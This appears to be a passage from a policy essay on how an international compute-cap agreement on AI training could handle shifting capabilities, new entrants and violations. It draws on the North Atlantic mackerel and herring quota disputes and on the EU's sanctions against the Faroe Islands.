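Country B would fail this test after catching up, because its obligation would still be to stay under the same cap and only its alternatives would have improved. A shift in the capability gap would also be hard to call unforeseen if the members had spent months negotiating over it. In 1973 the International Court of Justice rejected a similar argument from Iceland, which had promised Britain in 1961 that disputes over wider Icelandic fishing limits could go to the court. Iceland claimed that changed circumstances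 had ended the promise, but the court held that the change had not radically transformed what Iceland had agreed to do.

Finke suggests that Article 62 would most likely apply if a country outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. That is plausible if the agreement ignores outsiders. But if it includes a clause about them, the drafters have foreseen the problem, and the clause will probably be the only remedy, so they need to draft it carefully.

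### Five years, then conditions from a new body

Finke's own proposal assumes that NATO's members and China agree to cap the compute used in any training run. It concerns when to raise the cap, which is a separate question from how to divide benefits. Finke judges possible conditions for raising it by four criteria, ranked here in Finke's order of importance. A condition should track the real level of risk even when companies try to game it (accuracy), leave states enough control over their own policy (sovereignty), let members tell when it has been met (verifiability), and resemble something that has worked before (precedent).

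No condition does well on all four. A fixed end date is easy to verify and has many precedents, but it arrives whether or not AI has become safer. Progress in safety research tracks the risk much better, but experts would argue about whether it was sufficient, and earlier treaties offer little precedent.

Finke recommends an agreement that would last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for loosening the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. Members would have to accept the conditions, and if they could not, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Finke borrows the idea of settling details later from the 1985 convention on the ozone layer, which committed countries mainly to research and led to binding limits two years afterwards. The AI agreement would differ by applying limits from the start.

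Putting off the conditions makes signing easier, and five years of evidence should improve them. The proposal is weakest on what happens if members agree on neither conditions nor an extension. The cap would then presumably end, as the herring shares did, and the member that minded this least would have the most leverage. Five years is also a long time to leave the division of benefits unchanged, given how much the gap between American and Chinese models has varied since 2023. The proposal would be stronger if the old cap stayed in force until members accepted a replacement, and if they reviewed the shares during the five years.

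### Does four months' notice suit both sides?

Finke would also allow a member to leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Judging by the fastest frontier facility so far, that is the shortest time an outsider that already had the chips would need to build a data centre. A member that gave notice on the day construction began would be free of the cap just as the outsider's site was ready.

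The table shows how the calculation changes when the threat comes from another member. It assumes that a leader already has large data centres it could switch to training, while a follower would have to build them, which takes four to 12 months.

| Who leaves, and why | With four months' notice | With 12 months' notice |
|---|---|---|
| The leader, because an outsider is building | It is free when the fastest possible site is ready | It may stay bound for eight months after that |
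| The leader, because a member is catching up | The follower may start training up to eight months later than the leader | The follower has time to build |
| A rising member, to use its new strength | It can prepare quietly first, which leaves the others four months to respond | The others have longer to respond, or to persuade it to stay |

Four months therefore suits a leader worried about outsiders, provided it detects their construction at once. If detection took three months, the leader would not be free to restart until month seven, three months after the fastest site was ready. The same four months threatens a follower, because the leader could restart well before it could. The follower's government might build spare data centres as a precaution, which is part of what the agreement was meant to prevent.

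One answer is to have two notice periods, with 12 months for ordinary departures and four months when the members' inspectors confirm that an outsider is building. Twelve months is longer than the seven-month lead that Finke assumes, so a leader whose rival is catching up might break the cap instead of waiting. Members could reward waiting, for example by letting a departing state keep using shared data centres until its notice expired. They should also revisit the length of the notice periods as the agreement ages, because in Gan's model, the longer a pause has lasted, the faster a follower can catch the paused leader.

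### A sample trigger clause, and how to abuse it

A clause that combined these choices might read as follows.

> Every three months, the joint assessment office tests each member's strongest models, including unreleased ones. If the gap between the two leading members has changed by four months or more since the members last set the shares, and the next round of tests confirms this, any member may call a review. The review lasts at most 90 days. If it ends without agreement, the shares move towards the formula in the annex by no more than five percentage points a year. The compute cap stays in force throughout. If the office finds that a state outside the agreement is building a data centre that could exceed the cap, any member may leave with four months' notice. Otherwise, a member must give 12 months' notice.

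The second round of tests guards against noise, and the five-point limit gives the losing country time to adjust, as the phase-in on Georges Bank did. The limit also makes manipulation less effective. In the earlier example, B inflated its measured compute until the formula entitled it to 71.5 per cent. Starting from 40 per cent, B would need more than six years to reach that share at five points a year, and a guaranteed minimum of 35 per cent for A would cap B's share at 65 per cent.

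Countries could still abuse the clause. A follower could train its models for the tests to force a review, and a leader could do the same to hide that its lead was shrinking. A country could also keep its best model from the office, which could not easily find out that the model existed. But cheating would gain a country less than it would under a formula based directly on capability, because the tests only open a review and do not set the shares.

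The provision on outsiders is more dangerous because a member that wanted to leave quickly could create the emergency itself. It might let its companies sell chips to a friendly state, wait for construction to start and then give four months' notice. The members could deny the shorter notice period to any country whose exports had helped, just as Article 62 does not let a state invoke a change caused by its own breach, but it would be difficult to prove within four months that the exports had helped.

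Much of the evidence about foreign data centres would also come from one member's spies, who would not want to reveal their methods. If the office accepted such claims without checking them, it would risk raising false alarms. If it needed every major member's consent before raising an alarm, a member that benefited from delay could block a justified one.

Testing every three months would be demanding as well. The herring countries had a joint report on the distribution of the stock in 2014, and according to the Coastal States Working Group (2024), the effort to update it began at a meeting in October 2019. An office could not operate the trigger with out-of-date data, so it would need permanent staff and a budget that no single member could cut off.

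A member that expected to lose a review could give 12 months' notice of withdrawal on the review's first day, just to frighten the others. Banning notices during reviews would stop this, but a rival could then keep calling reviews to trap a member that really wanted to leave. The members could limit both tactics by banning notices only during a review's 90 days and letting each country call one review every two years.

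## Bringing in countries that become important later

The trigger clause lets members leave quickly when an outsider starts building a data centre. Members would usually do better to bring the outsider into the agreement, if everyone can agree on what it should get. The countries that fish for mackerel in the northeast Atlantic have been trying to agree on shares for almost 20 years and still have no agreement that includes all of them.

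### Iceland and the Faroes set their own quotas

The mackerel arrangement of 1999 covered the EU, Norway and the Faroe Islands. Iceland had asked to join the talks as a coastal state, but the members kept it out because few mackerel came into its waters. In 2006 its boats caught about 4,000 tonnes. Two years later they caught more than 110,000, mostly inside Iceland's own exclusive economic zone, where no other country could stop them. The members gave Iceland a full seat only around 2010. By then it had an established fishery and little reason to accept a small share.

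The Faroes broke away at about the same time. Their share had been about 5 per cent, and they argued that much more of the stock now fed in their waters. They set their own quota at 85,000 tonnes for 2010 and 150,000 for 2011, and Iceland set its own at about 147,000 tonnes for 2011. The EU and Norway kept dividing most of the recommended catch between themselves, so the total was far above the recommended level. In August 2010, fishermen in the Scottish port of Peterhead stopped a Faroese trawler from landing its mackerel.

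### Partial deals from 2014 to 2024

In March 2014 the EU, Norway and the Faroes agreed terms for five years. The Faroes got 12.6 per cent, more than double their old share. The EU took 49.3 per cent and Norway 22.5, and the three parties reserved the remaining 15.6 per cent for everyone else.

Iceland had taken part in the talks but was not part of the deal. It set a quota of 147,547 tonnes (IceNews, *Iceland sets mackerel quota*, 2014), or 11.9 per cent of the three parties' limit of 1,240,000 tonnes. Greenland, where mackerel had first turned up in 2011, allowed a catch of 100,000 tonnes, another 8 per cent. Together, these two quotas exceeded the reserve, without counting the catch of Russia, which fishes for mackerel in international waters.

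The three parties kept their deal going for several years. In October 2017 they agreed on a catch limit of about 816,000 tonnes for 2018 and a management strategy up to 2021, as FiskerForum's *Coastal States strike mackerel agreement* (2017) reported. But the shares lapsed at the end of 2020, just as the United Kingdom left the EU's fisheries system and became a separate coastal state. Norway and the Faroes lost their access to British waters and raised their quotas, Norway to 35 per cent of the advised catch for 2021 and the Faroes to 19.6 per cent. All countries' quotas for that year added up to about 40 per cent more than the advised catch.

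The repairs began in 2023, when Norway and the UK made a deal that let Norwegian boats fish for mackerel in the British zone for the first time since Brexit, according to a case paper by Norway's fisheries directorate (Fiskeridirektoratet, 2025). The next year, the Faroes joined them in a three-party quota deal due to run through 2026 (IceNews, *Agreement reached for Northeast Atlantic mackerel quotas between Norway, Faroe Islands, UK*, 2024).

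By then the stock was in trouble. ICES advised a catch of no more than 174,357 tonnes for 2026. The directorate called this historically low, 70 per cent below the advice for 2025 and 77 per cent below that year's expected catch, which implies an expected catch of about 758,000 tonnes.

### The four-party record of December 2025

On 15 December 2025, Iceland joined the UK, Norway and the Faroes in an interim arrangement that lasts at least through 2028. The record the Scottish Government published gives two sets of shares. The "coastal State shares" are what each party recognises as the others' entitlement for the time being, and the net shares are what each may catch after they swap quota.

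| Party | Coastal state share | Net share after swaps | Quota for 2026 (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 25.36% | 30.55% | 91,348 |
| Norway | 28.24% | 26.40% | 78,939 |
| Faroe Islands | 13.35% | 12.00% | 35,881 |
| Iceland | 12.50% | 10.50% | 31,396 |
| All four | 79.45% | 79.45% | about 237,600 |

The UK gained the 5.19 percentage points that the other three gave up between them. Access to fishing waters seems to have been a large part of the exchange. Iceland's Directorate of Fisheries' *Mackerel allocation for the 2025/2026 fishing year* (2026) describes considerable changes for Icelandic boats because they could catch more in Norwegian and Faroese waters. Norway and the UK, like Iceland and the Faroes, made their access conditional on neither changing its coastal state share, according to the Scottish Government.

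The four parties set the total allowable catch at 299,010 tonnes. This was 48 per cent less than in 2025, as WeAreAquaculture's *Norway, UK, Iceland and Faroe Islands agree to a 48% reduction* reported, but 71 per cent more than ICES had advised. Their quotas alone exceeded the advice by more than a third.

The EU and Greenland were not part of the agreement. The European Commission objected that the four parties had not consulted it beforehand, according to The Brussels Times' *EU angry over Atlantic mackerel fishing quotas set without it*. The EU had set a provisional limit of 156,921 tonnes for the first half of the year, 90 per cent of the advised catch. The EU fishing industry complained to World Fishing that the EU still chaired the mackerel consultations but had not recently taken part in the real negotiations.

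The EU would be hard to add later because the four have already allotted themselves 79.45 per cent of the mackerel. The EU held 49.3 per cent in 2014, when the UK was a member. Subtracting the UK's share under its trade agreement with the EU, 27.83 per cent, leaves the EU with a claim of roughly 21.5 per cent. That claim and the four's shares add up to about 101 per cent, with nothing left for Greenland or Russia.

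The Scottish Government's *UK, Norway, Faroe Islands and Iceland reach mackerel arrangement* (2025) estimates that the deal's added cooperation would reduce the coastal states' catch from almost 118 per cent of the limit to about 107.5 per cent. That lower catch would still be 184 per cent of what scientists advised. Russia, which is not a coastal state for mackerel, then set itself a quota of 67,548 tonnes, and other countries' measures against its fishing took effect in August 2026. Russia's quota brings the total to about 389,000 tonnes, close to the 400,000 tonnes that scientists now expect to be caught in 2026.

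### The talks of autumn 2026

At the end of September, ICES advised a mackerel catch of 352,938 tonnes for 2027, about twice its figure for 2026. NewsIreland.EU's *Scientists advise cutting mackerel catch* (2026) reported the same advice as a cut of 11 per cent, which is also correct because the advised catch is still lower than what countries were catching.

Ian Gatt, who leads a Scottish industry group, said the improvement vindicated the higher limit for 2026 (Strong (2026), in *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase*). The improvement is weak evidence for his view because the stock had only just risen above a critical limit. Havforskningsinstituttet noted that crossing this limit greatly affects the advice, so a slightly lower estimate could have brought the advised catch down again. Gatt accepted that the stock was still short of the size that would give the largest sustainable catch.

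The coastal states agreed in London on 22 October to follow the advice for 2027, with Russia outside the agreement (Kringvarp Føroya's *Semja um makrelin* (2026)). The Faroese broadcaster reported no new division of the catch. The four parties' shares would entitle them to about 280,000 of the 352,938 tonnes, leaving about 73,000 for the EU, Greenland and Russia. If the EU and Greenland again take around 28 per cent, the share implied by the Scottish estimate, they will take about 99,000 tonnes between them. As of December 2026, the mackerel countries are therefore in the same position as the herring countries have been for years, with an agreed total and quotas that probably add up to more.

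### Why the dispute has lasted so long

The mackerel's movement led to a dispute partly because the mackerel agreement had no rule for a country outside it. The haddock on Georges Bank also moved, but Canada lost its majority there without a quarrel because a formula already covered both Canada and the United States. From about 2020, surveys found far fewer mackerel in Icelandic waters, and Iceland's boats took more of their catch on the high seas. That weakened Iceland's position and made access to its neighbours' waters more valuable, which may be why it signed in 2025 after so many failed rounds. This later shift also supports the view of Kapstein and colleagues that uncertainty about the migration was a large part of the problem.

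Østhagen, Spijkers and Totland (2020), in *Collapse of cooperation?*, put more weight on politics and science. Fishing industries strongly influenced what each government could offer, and the countries disagreed over how to measure the stock and had not settled the principles for allocating it. Østhagen et al. suggest starting with an agreement on the science.

The influence of industry is easy to believe. Even with a much smaller quota, Iceland could earn 15 to 18 billion krónur from mackerel exports in the 2026 season, according to *Einn makrílfarmur skilar yfir 400 milljóna króna verðmæti* (Unnarsson, 2026). Few ministers would give up part of that for a fish stock they cannot protect alone. Countries have since partly followed the advice to start with science. The four parties welcomed an updated report on where the mackerel live and asked for a new one every year, and in 2026 the coastal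 states accepted the total catch that scientists recommended. They still have not agreed on how to divide it. Shared data may be necessary, but countries still have to turn a distribution map into percentage shares, and each prefers the method that gives it more.

The EU industry says the 2025 deal rewards other countries for the years in which they set quotas unilaterally. The shares of the three countries it has in mind fit this explanation, which is the most uncomfortable one for anyone designing an agreement.

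| Country | Share in 2014 | Own quota for 2021, as a share of advice | Coastal state share in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 22.5% | 35.0% | 28.24% |
| Faroe Islands | 12.6% | 19.6% | 13.35% |
| Iceland | 11.9% (its own quota) | 16.5% | 12.50% |

Each country took much more than its earlier share, then settled for a share between the two. The Faroes had already done this once, going from about 5 per cent to 12.6 per cent in 2014. But a fair formula would also have given a larger share to a country whose waters held more fish, so we cannot tell from the table how much of each gain was a reward for overfishing and how much was due to the migration. Norway's gain is the clearest, and Iceland's is very small.

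Iceland gained a larger share of the mackerel catch, but its net quota for 2026 is about a fifth of the 147,547 tonnes it allowed itself in 2014. Poor survival of young mackerel may account for some of the decline, but catching more than the advised amount year after year probably made it worse. If Iceland had accepted 11.9 per cent in 2014 and the others had kept to the advice, Iceland would probably be better off now.

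### Each newcomer makes the next one harder to admit

A newcomer is a country outside the original bargain that later gains the means to share in it or upset it. To admit one, existing members have to give up part of their own share. If they offer a lot, other countries learn that they can gain by causing trouble, and if they offer too little, the newcomer stays out and undermines the limits. The law gives little guidance on how much to offer. Under the 1995 UN agreement on fish stocks that reach the high seas, states with a "real interest" may join the regional body that manages those stocks, but the agreement does not specify how large their share should be.

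Some existing members must also give something up to admit a new country, and they will disagree about which ones. *The Stability of Fishing Agreements with Entry* (Ellefsen, 2013) uses game theory to study this problem for mackerel, with Iceland as the entrant to an agreement among the EU, Norway and the Faroes. The made-up countries A and B can illustrate the same difficulty with simpler numbers, which are not Ellefsen's.

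After B caught up, A could get 30 outside the agreement and B could get 45. Inside it, with the payment between them, A got 42.5 and B got 57.5. Country C then learns to train models as advanced as theirs. If C stays outside and keeps racing, A and B each get 10 a year less from the agreement, and C gets 15. If C joins and accepts the limits, the total is 100 again, shared among the three countries.

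A and B gain by admitting C for any payment below 20, and C gains by joining for any payment above 15. Suppose they settle on 18. Neither A nor B can pay this alone, because each is only 12.5 above its outside option and would leave if it paid more than that. Each therefore has to contribute at least 5.5. A and B can argue indefinitely over how to split the remaining 7, and C stays outside the agreement and keeps racing until they agree.

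Then D arrives in the same position as C. If D also gets 18, A and B have 64 between them, but they could get 75 by abandoning the agreement. A race among four countries would presumably be worse for everybody than a race between two, so their outside options may have fallen. If each has fallen by 5, A and B need 65, which leaves 35 for C and D, or 17.5 each. C's share of 18 is now slightly too high, but C already has it and D will ask for the same.

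The price also affects countries without a significant AI programme. If it costs 10 a year to build enough data centres to be taken seriously, and members pay 18 to any country they take seriously, building them is a good investment even for a government that does not want advanced AI. A record of catches plays the same role in a fishery, since claims are usually based on it.

An AI agreement that caps the size of any single training run has one advantage over fishing quotas, because admitting a new country doesn't reduce anyone else's allowance. Members would still have to give the newcomer access, money or votes, and there would be one more country that might cheat. A cap on each country's total compute would bring back the mackerel problem, because every new share would have to come out of an existing one.

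### How a country could become a newcomer in AI

No country controlled when mackerel moved into Icelandic waters, but members of an AI agreement would have some influence over which countries develop advanced AI and when. Most ways of developing it depend on goods that a few countries control.

| Route | Countries it suits | Warning for members | What members can withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data centres | States with cheap energy and capital, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia | 4 to 12 months | Chips, cloud companies' participation |
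| Imported chips for domestic developers | Japan, South Korea, India, France | Some months, if members track deliveries | Chips and their replacements |
| Open-weight models | Any country with enough chips to run them | None | Future releases, but not models already out |
| Domestic breakthrough | States with strong researchers and modest compute | Probably none | Very little |

The Gulf states are the closest parallel to Iceland in 2007. In 2025 American companies and the Emirati firm G42 announced a campus in Abu Dhabi that they plan to expand to five gigawatts. As long as American companies run such a site and the chips need American export licences, the host has limited power to train whatever it wants. But the buildings, electricity and machines are on its territory. If a later government took control of the site, or threatened to, its bargaining position would suddenly change.

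Imported chips matter most for countries that already have engineers and companies able to use them. France has Mistral, which develops competitive models, and South Korea makes much of the memory that AI chips need. Both are American allies. An agreement between the United States and China would have to settle whether an ally's progress counts as its own or as American. China would have reason to worry that a newly capable ally might train models that the United States had promised not to train.

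Open-weight models probably create the most newcomers, but also the weakest ones. A country that downloads a model gets a system a few months behind the frontier, but not the ability to produce the next one. Such a country matters to an agreement mainly if the model is already dangerous or if the country has enough compute to train it further.

A domestic breakthrough is less likely than the other routes but much harder to deal with. If a research group found a way to reach the frontier with a small fraction of the usual compute, its country might stay under every threshold the members were watching. The members also could not pressure that country by threatening to withhold chips, because it would no longer need many. DeepSeek's V3, which beat GPT-4's score with about a sixth of the compute, was a mild example of such a breakthrough, though everyone was already watching China.

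Some states could undermine an agreement without training any AI models. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and the Netherlands is home to the only company that makes the machines that print the most advanced ones. If either sold freely to non-members, the agreement's limits would not hold for long. Leaving them out because they have no leading model would be a mistake like that of the salmon treaty's negotiators, who underestimated Alaska.

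### Reserving a share

Members can set aside part of the total catch for countries that come later. Norway and Russia leave about 14 per cent of Barents Sea cod to other countries, and this arrangement has lasted because those countries mostly take their fish through agreements with the two owners. The 2014 mackerel reserve was similar in size, at 15.6 per cent, but it failed. The three parties chose the figure without the agreement of the countries it was meant for, and Iceland and Greenland together wanted more.

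In the A and B example, a reserve of 18 would be enough for C but leave nothing for D. A reserve of 35 would cover both, but it would leave A and B with only 65 from the first day. They could get 75 without an agreement until a newcomer appeared, so they would not sign. The most they can set aside at the start is 25. A reserve can therefore cover one newcomer but not several, and members will be tempted to use it themselves if the newcomer is slow to arrive.

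They could lend the reserve out a year at a time, so that they give up less by holding it. For compute, they would lend capacity that the user can give back, such as time in a data centre, rather than permission to build a new one. The four mackerel parties are considering something like a yearly reserve. Their record refers to a "Stock Protection Reserve" for fishing parties such as Russia, at a level they would decide each year. This would keep the members in control, but outsiders could not plan around a share that may shrink the next year.

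### Graded membership

An agreement can have grades of membership with different duties, rather than only full members and outsiders. In the mackerel talks, which already have two grades, coastal states negotiate shares and fishing parties are at best offered some of what is left. The danger is that a country may be moved up too late. Iceland spent years in the lower grade, and the members moved it up only after its catch had grown too large for the old grades to make sense.

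For AI, countries in the lowest grade might register their large chip clusters and refuse to host training runs above the cap for others, in return for access to members' models. A country whose compute passed a set level would move to a grade with inspections and a vote on the cap. This move should be automatic, because members who had to approve it would have the same reason to delay that the EU and Norway had. Draft AI treaties that set up a council could let it check the compute measurement but not block the move.

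The top grade must not be too attractive. If a certain amount of compute brought both a vote and a larger allowance, governments would build up to that amount to get them, just as Pacific island states have a reason to attract boats. It would be safer for the higher grades to carry more duties than benefits, and for most of the benefits to go to countries that stay in the lower grades. The Non-Proliferation Treaty avoided rewarding countries that built nuclear weapons later by closing its top grade to them, but this left some of them outside the treaty.

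### Conditions of entry written at the start

Members could also write into the agreement what a new country must do to join and what it will receive. It might have to declare its chips, stop any training above the cap and accept inspectors, and in return get a share set by the same formula as everyone else's. C could then join without a negotiation, and could not win better terms by racing for another year. If such a rule had existed in 1999, Iceland would have had a claim in 2007 without needing a large catch to prove it.

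If members fix an offer in advance, they have to do so without knowing what a later entrant such as C could get outside the agreement. If the offer is 17 and C can get 15 outside, C joins. If C has made a breakthrough and can get 25, it stays out, and members will then want to raise the offer. C knows this, so it may hold out for more even when 17 is enough. Members could make the offer harder to raise, for instance by requiring all of them to agree. A single member could then block an increase when C is bluffing, but could also block one that C needs to make joining worthwhile.

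Iceland's position improved every year it waited, because it was building up a record of catches. An AI agreement could instead reward joining early by making its most generous offer before a country has built anything, say 17 for joining then and 15.5 for joining once its data centres are running. The gap between the two offers cannot be wide, because C will refuse anything below 15, and A and B would still prefer giving it a little more to leaving it outside.

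I would not expect any one of these devices to be enough, and they fit together fairly well.

For example, a Gulf state with a large foreign-run data-center campus would enter the lowest grade at signing, register the campus and receive model access. If it later bought its own chips and passed the threshold, it would move up a grade, accept inspectors and draw its allowance from the reserve at the rate set in the agreement. It would gain little by building faster to get a better deal, and the United States and China would not have to bargain over its terms during construction.

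This scheme poorly suits a country that becomes important through a breakthrough, because it may not need the chips or models that members can offer. Members could still offer it money, a vote, and the reduced danger that would come from its joining. They would have a better chance of persuading it if its officials had already spent some years inside the agreement, at a lower grade of membership, seeing the same test results as everyone else.

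## Detecting violations and responding to them

Test results shared with all members can also show that a member has broken the rules, but not why. A member that still benefits from the agreement may cheat because it would gain even more by exceeding its limit while the others stay within theirs. Another may exceed its limit because the terms have become worse for it than having no agreement.

The A and B example shows why the difference matters. After B catches up and receives its payment from A, it is 12.5 a year better off inside the agreement than outside. Suppose B could gain another 8 a year by secretly using more compute than its allowance. If inspectors have an even chance of catching it, B would lose on average by cheating when the penalty is more than 16.

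If A never agreed to the payment, B would gain 5 a year by leaving and would recover a one-off penalty of 16 in a little over three years. To keep B in through penalties, the other members would have to make it lose more than 5 a year indefinitely, and they would bear some of the cost themselves. A could get the same result by paying B slightly more than 5 a year.

Secrecy is a fairly good clue to whether a country violating an agreement is cheating or dissatisfied with the terms. A cheat needs the others to keep to their limits, so it hides its violations, whereas a dissatisfied country usually complains first, as Canada did over salmon and Japan over battleships. Secrecy is a weaker clue in AI, because a dissatisfied country might also want a secret head start before leaving.

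### Mistaking bad luck for cheating

Members may also punish a country that has done nothing wrong. *Cooperative and Non-Cooperative Harvesting in a Stochastic Sequential Fishery* (Laukkanen 2000) models the salmon fishery of the northern Baltic, where an offshore fleet fishes first and an inshore fleet catches the salmon on their way back to the rivers. The inshore fleet can see how many fish the offshore fleet left, but the offshore fleet cannot see how many the inshore fleet left to spawn. It sees only how many salmon turn up the next season, which also depends on how many young fish survived a disease.

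If few salmon turn up, either the inshore fleet overfished or the young fish died. In Laukkanen's model, the fleets agree on a trigger level in advance. When the stock falls below it, both fleets spend a set number of years fishing as hard as they would without an agreement, then go back to cooperating. They do this even though both have kept the agreement and the offshore fleet can work that out. If the offshore fleet never responded to low stocks, the inshore fleet would have no reason to limit its catch.

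Laukkanen first assumed that the number of young fish could be up to 50 per cent above or below average. An agreement could then last, and it gave the offshore fleet 1.5 to 1.9 times its profit from open competition and the inshore fleet about 9 to 14 times its own. Punishment phases lasted two to 11 years but would start less than once in 280 years. When the variation was 60 per cent or more, no agreement worked. A bad season was too weak a sign of how the inshore fleet had behaved, so the inshore fleet would leave few fish and the offshore fleet would do better by cheating.

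Counting the spawning fish removes the doubt, and cooperation can then survive even large variation, but only for a narrow range of ways to divide the gains. If the agreement gives the two fleets' profits equal weight, counting raises the offshore fleet's expected profit from 554 million to 585 million Finnish markka but lowers the inshore fleet's from 296 million to 270 million. A country may therefore resist inspection because it benefits from secrecy, even if it intends to comply.

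Miller and colleagues also cite a related finding that better information about a fish stock always helps countries when they cooperate but can harm them considerably when they compete. Members of an AI agreement should therefore decide at the start who keeps the inspectors' records if the agreement ends.

An unexpectedly good year for AI research is the counterpart of a bad year for young salmon. Suppose B's newest model performs at a level that would have taken three times the compute cap a year earlier. B may have used hidden compute, or it may have found better methods, as DeepSeek did with V3.

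B may be more likely to be honest than cheating even after such a jump. Suppose that B cheats in one year out of ten, and that such a jump occurs in 60 per cent of the years when it cheats and 10 per cent of the years when it is honest. Over 1,000 years, B would produce about 60 jumps in the 100 years it cheated and about 90 in the 900 years it was honest. Only 40 per cent of the jumps would come from cheating, so punishing every jump would usually mean punishing an honest country.

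Members could instead treat a jump as grounds for an inspection. Inspectors could compare B's declared training compute with its data centres' records. If this check found a mismatch for 70 per cent of cheating countries and 5 per cent of honest ones, a mismatch would raise the probability that B was cheating from 40 to about 90 per cent, and matching records would lower it to about 17 per cent. An honest country would still have to let inspectors close to the methods behind its breakthrough, which may be its most valuable secret.

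### The EU's sanctions on the Faroe Islands

The other countries sharing the herring stock easily detected the Faroe Islands' decision to take a larger share in 2013, because the Faroese government announced it. The Faroes had held 5.16 per cent of the catch since 2007. For 2013, scientists advised cutting the total catch by 26 per cent. According to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 793/2013* (2013), Faroese delegates refused to keep their old share during months of talks but did not propose a new one. The other four parties went ahead without them and set aside 31,000 tonnes for the Faroes. In March the Faroes gave themselves 105,230 tonnes, 17 per cent of the advised total, saying that more herring had been coming into their waters. The Commission found reports that herring sometimes stayed there longer, but no evidence of a permanent increase.

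The Commission warned the Faroes in May, gave them a month to reply and adopted its measures on 20 August. It banned imports of fresh, frozen and canned herring and mackerel caught under Faroese control. It also closed EU ports, except in emergencies, to Faroese boats that fished for either species and to ships carrying the catch. The measures included mackerel because the same trawls catch both fish in summer, and because mackerel sales could have made up for lost herring sales. The Commission left out fish meal and oil, partly to spare businesses that had no direct part in the fishery.

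The Faroes were badly exposed to pressure from the EU. In 2014 fish made up 95 per cent of their goods exports, and nearly half of all their exports went to the EU (Auld 2017, *Trade Measures to Prevent Illegal Fishing and the WTO*). Their prime minister, Kaj Leo Holm Johannesen, said the EU's economy was 10,000 times bigger than theirs (Government of the Faroe Islands, *WTO Panel established today in the dispute between the Faroe Islands and the EU*).

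The Faroes answered with two legal cases, which Denmark, itself an EU member, had to bring on their behalf. The first, an arbitration under the Law of the Sea Convention about the duty to seek agreement on shared stocks, began four days before the Commission adopted the ban. In November the Faroes complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) that the measures broke trade law. The EU blocked their first request for a panel of judges, but the WTO set one up on 26 February 2014, as Agence Europe's *WTO to decide on EU-Faeroe island herring war* (2014) reported.

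Neither case reached a ruling. The AFP report *EU and Faroe Islands end 'herring war'* (2014) describes the settlement that the two sides announced in June 2014. The Faroes set a limit of 40,000 tonnes for that year, and the EU lifted its measures in August. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 896/2014* (2014) justified lifting them on the grounds that the Faroese limit would raise the total catch by 4.4 per cent and reduce the stock by only 0.4 per cent. It left future Faroese quotas open. The arbitrators closed their case in September at both sides' request (Permanent Court of Arbitration, *Termination Order*, 2014).

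The sanctions probably helped to cut the Faroese quota by 62 per cent in a year. But the Faroes had also won a much larger mackerel share in March 2014, and Johannesen called the legal cases "a vital tool" in ending the dispute (Government of the Faroe Islands' *Arbitral and WTO proceedings terminated*). Auld describes the new quota of 40,000 tonnes as slightly higher than the 31,000 that the other parties had set aside, but the 31,000 was for 2013, when the total was larger. As a share of each year's total, the new quota was almost double the amount set aside. Ian Gatt, the Scottish industry leader, told The Press and Journal that the Faroes would now expect 10 per cent instead of 5.

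The measures also reduced the EU's influence. In 2013 Faroese herring exports to Russia more than doubled, and Russia bought more than two-thirds of the total (Tallaksen, *Russia becomes key Faroese herring, mackerel market as sales in 2013 soar*, 2014). Before the dispute, as much as 80 per cent of Faroese fish exports had gone to the EU. By 2018 the figure was 43 per cent (The Moscow Times, *Faroe Islands Seek Russian Trade Deal on Fish Exports*, 2018). Russia's sanctions on Norwegian fish after 2014 had helped the Faroes sell fish in Russia, but the Faroese trade minister blamed the dispute: "We were wrong to trust the EU."

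For 2022 the Faroes set a herring quota of 131,989 tonnes, or 22 per cent of the agreed total (FiskerForum's *Message sent to coastal states as Faroes set pelagic quotas*). That was larger than the share for which the EU had sanctioned them nine years earlier. The Faroes cut their share back to 10 per cent in December 2024, when Norway offered them access to its waters. Norway's offer achieved about as much as the sanctions had, without pushing Faroese trade elsewhere.

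The legal question remains open. Auld thinks a trade panel might have objected to how the EU applied its rules, because the talks had broken down, the EU had its own problems with illegal fishing, and it may have had other motives. Members of an AI agreement could avoid many of these objections by writing the penalties into the text, so that every country accepts them before anyone breaks a limit.

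### The 2026 limits on Russian mackerel fishing

The North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission (NEAFC), which regulates fishing in international waters, tried a different response in 2026. Its members are the EU, the United Kingdom, Norway, Iceland, Russia, and Denmark (for the Faroes and Greenland). After Russia set itself a mackerel quota of 67,548 tonnes, the other members adopted an EU proposal in June to limit Russia's catch in international waters to 1,495 tonnes, about 2 per cent of that quota.

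Perishable News' *The European Commission Welcomes NEAFC Measures on Mackerel* (2026), a reprint of a Commission statement, reports that members' vessels may not refuel Russian boats that exceed the limit or take fish from them at sea. The EU, the UK and Iceland also chose to apply the rules in their own waters and to close their ports to Russian boats carrying more than the permitted amount of mackerel. Norway and the Faroes had not done so at the time of the statement. The Commission called the measures "not sufficient" and asked partners to go further, including by banning all transfers of fish at sea, since Russian boats make more than 100 such transfers a year without proper monitoring.

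The measures took effect on 28 August despite Russia's objection, according to Baird Maritime's *New measures in place to curb Russian mackerel fishing in North-East Atlantic*. A NEAFC decision does not bind a member that objects to it in time, so in practice the measures depend on other countries refusing to provide services.

The case against Russia was also less clear than the one against the Faroes. The Commission described Russia's quota as 22.5 per cent of the total allowable catch, but SeafoodSource's *North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission continues steps to address Russian mackerel fishing* objected that NEAFC had never agreed a total. The percentage roughly fits the 299,010 tonnes that the UK, Norway, Iceland and the Faroes had set among themselves, and the 1,495-tonne cap is exactly 0.5 per cent of that amount. But the four countries' total was itself 71 per cent above the scientific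 advice. If Russia kept to the cap, all countries' quotas together would fall from about 389,000 tonnes to 323,000, still 85 per cent above the advice, because Russia was responsible for less than a third of the excess.

A critic quoted in Inside Climate News' *Europe Opens a New Front in the Mackerel Wars* called the cap "a pretty obvious quota grab", because Russia had historically caught 20 to 22 per cent of the stock. The Commission replied that mackerel do not live in Russian waters and that the measure gave no quota to anyone else. It also said Russia's current share was almost five times its 2004 share. Both sides' numbers could be right if Russia's catch had grown since 2004.

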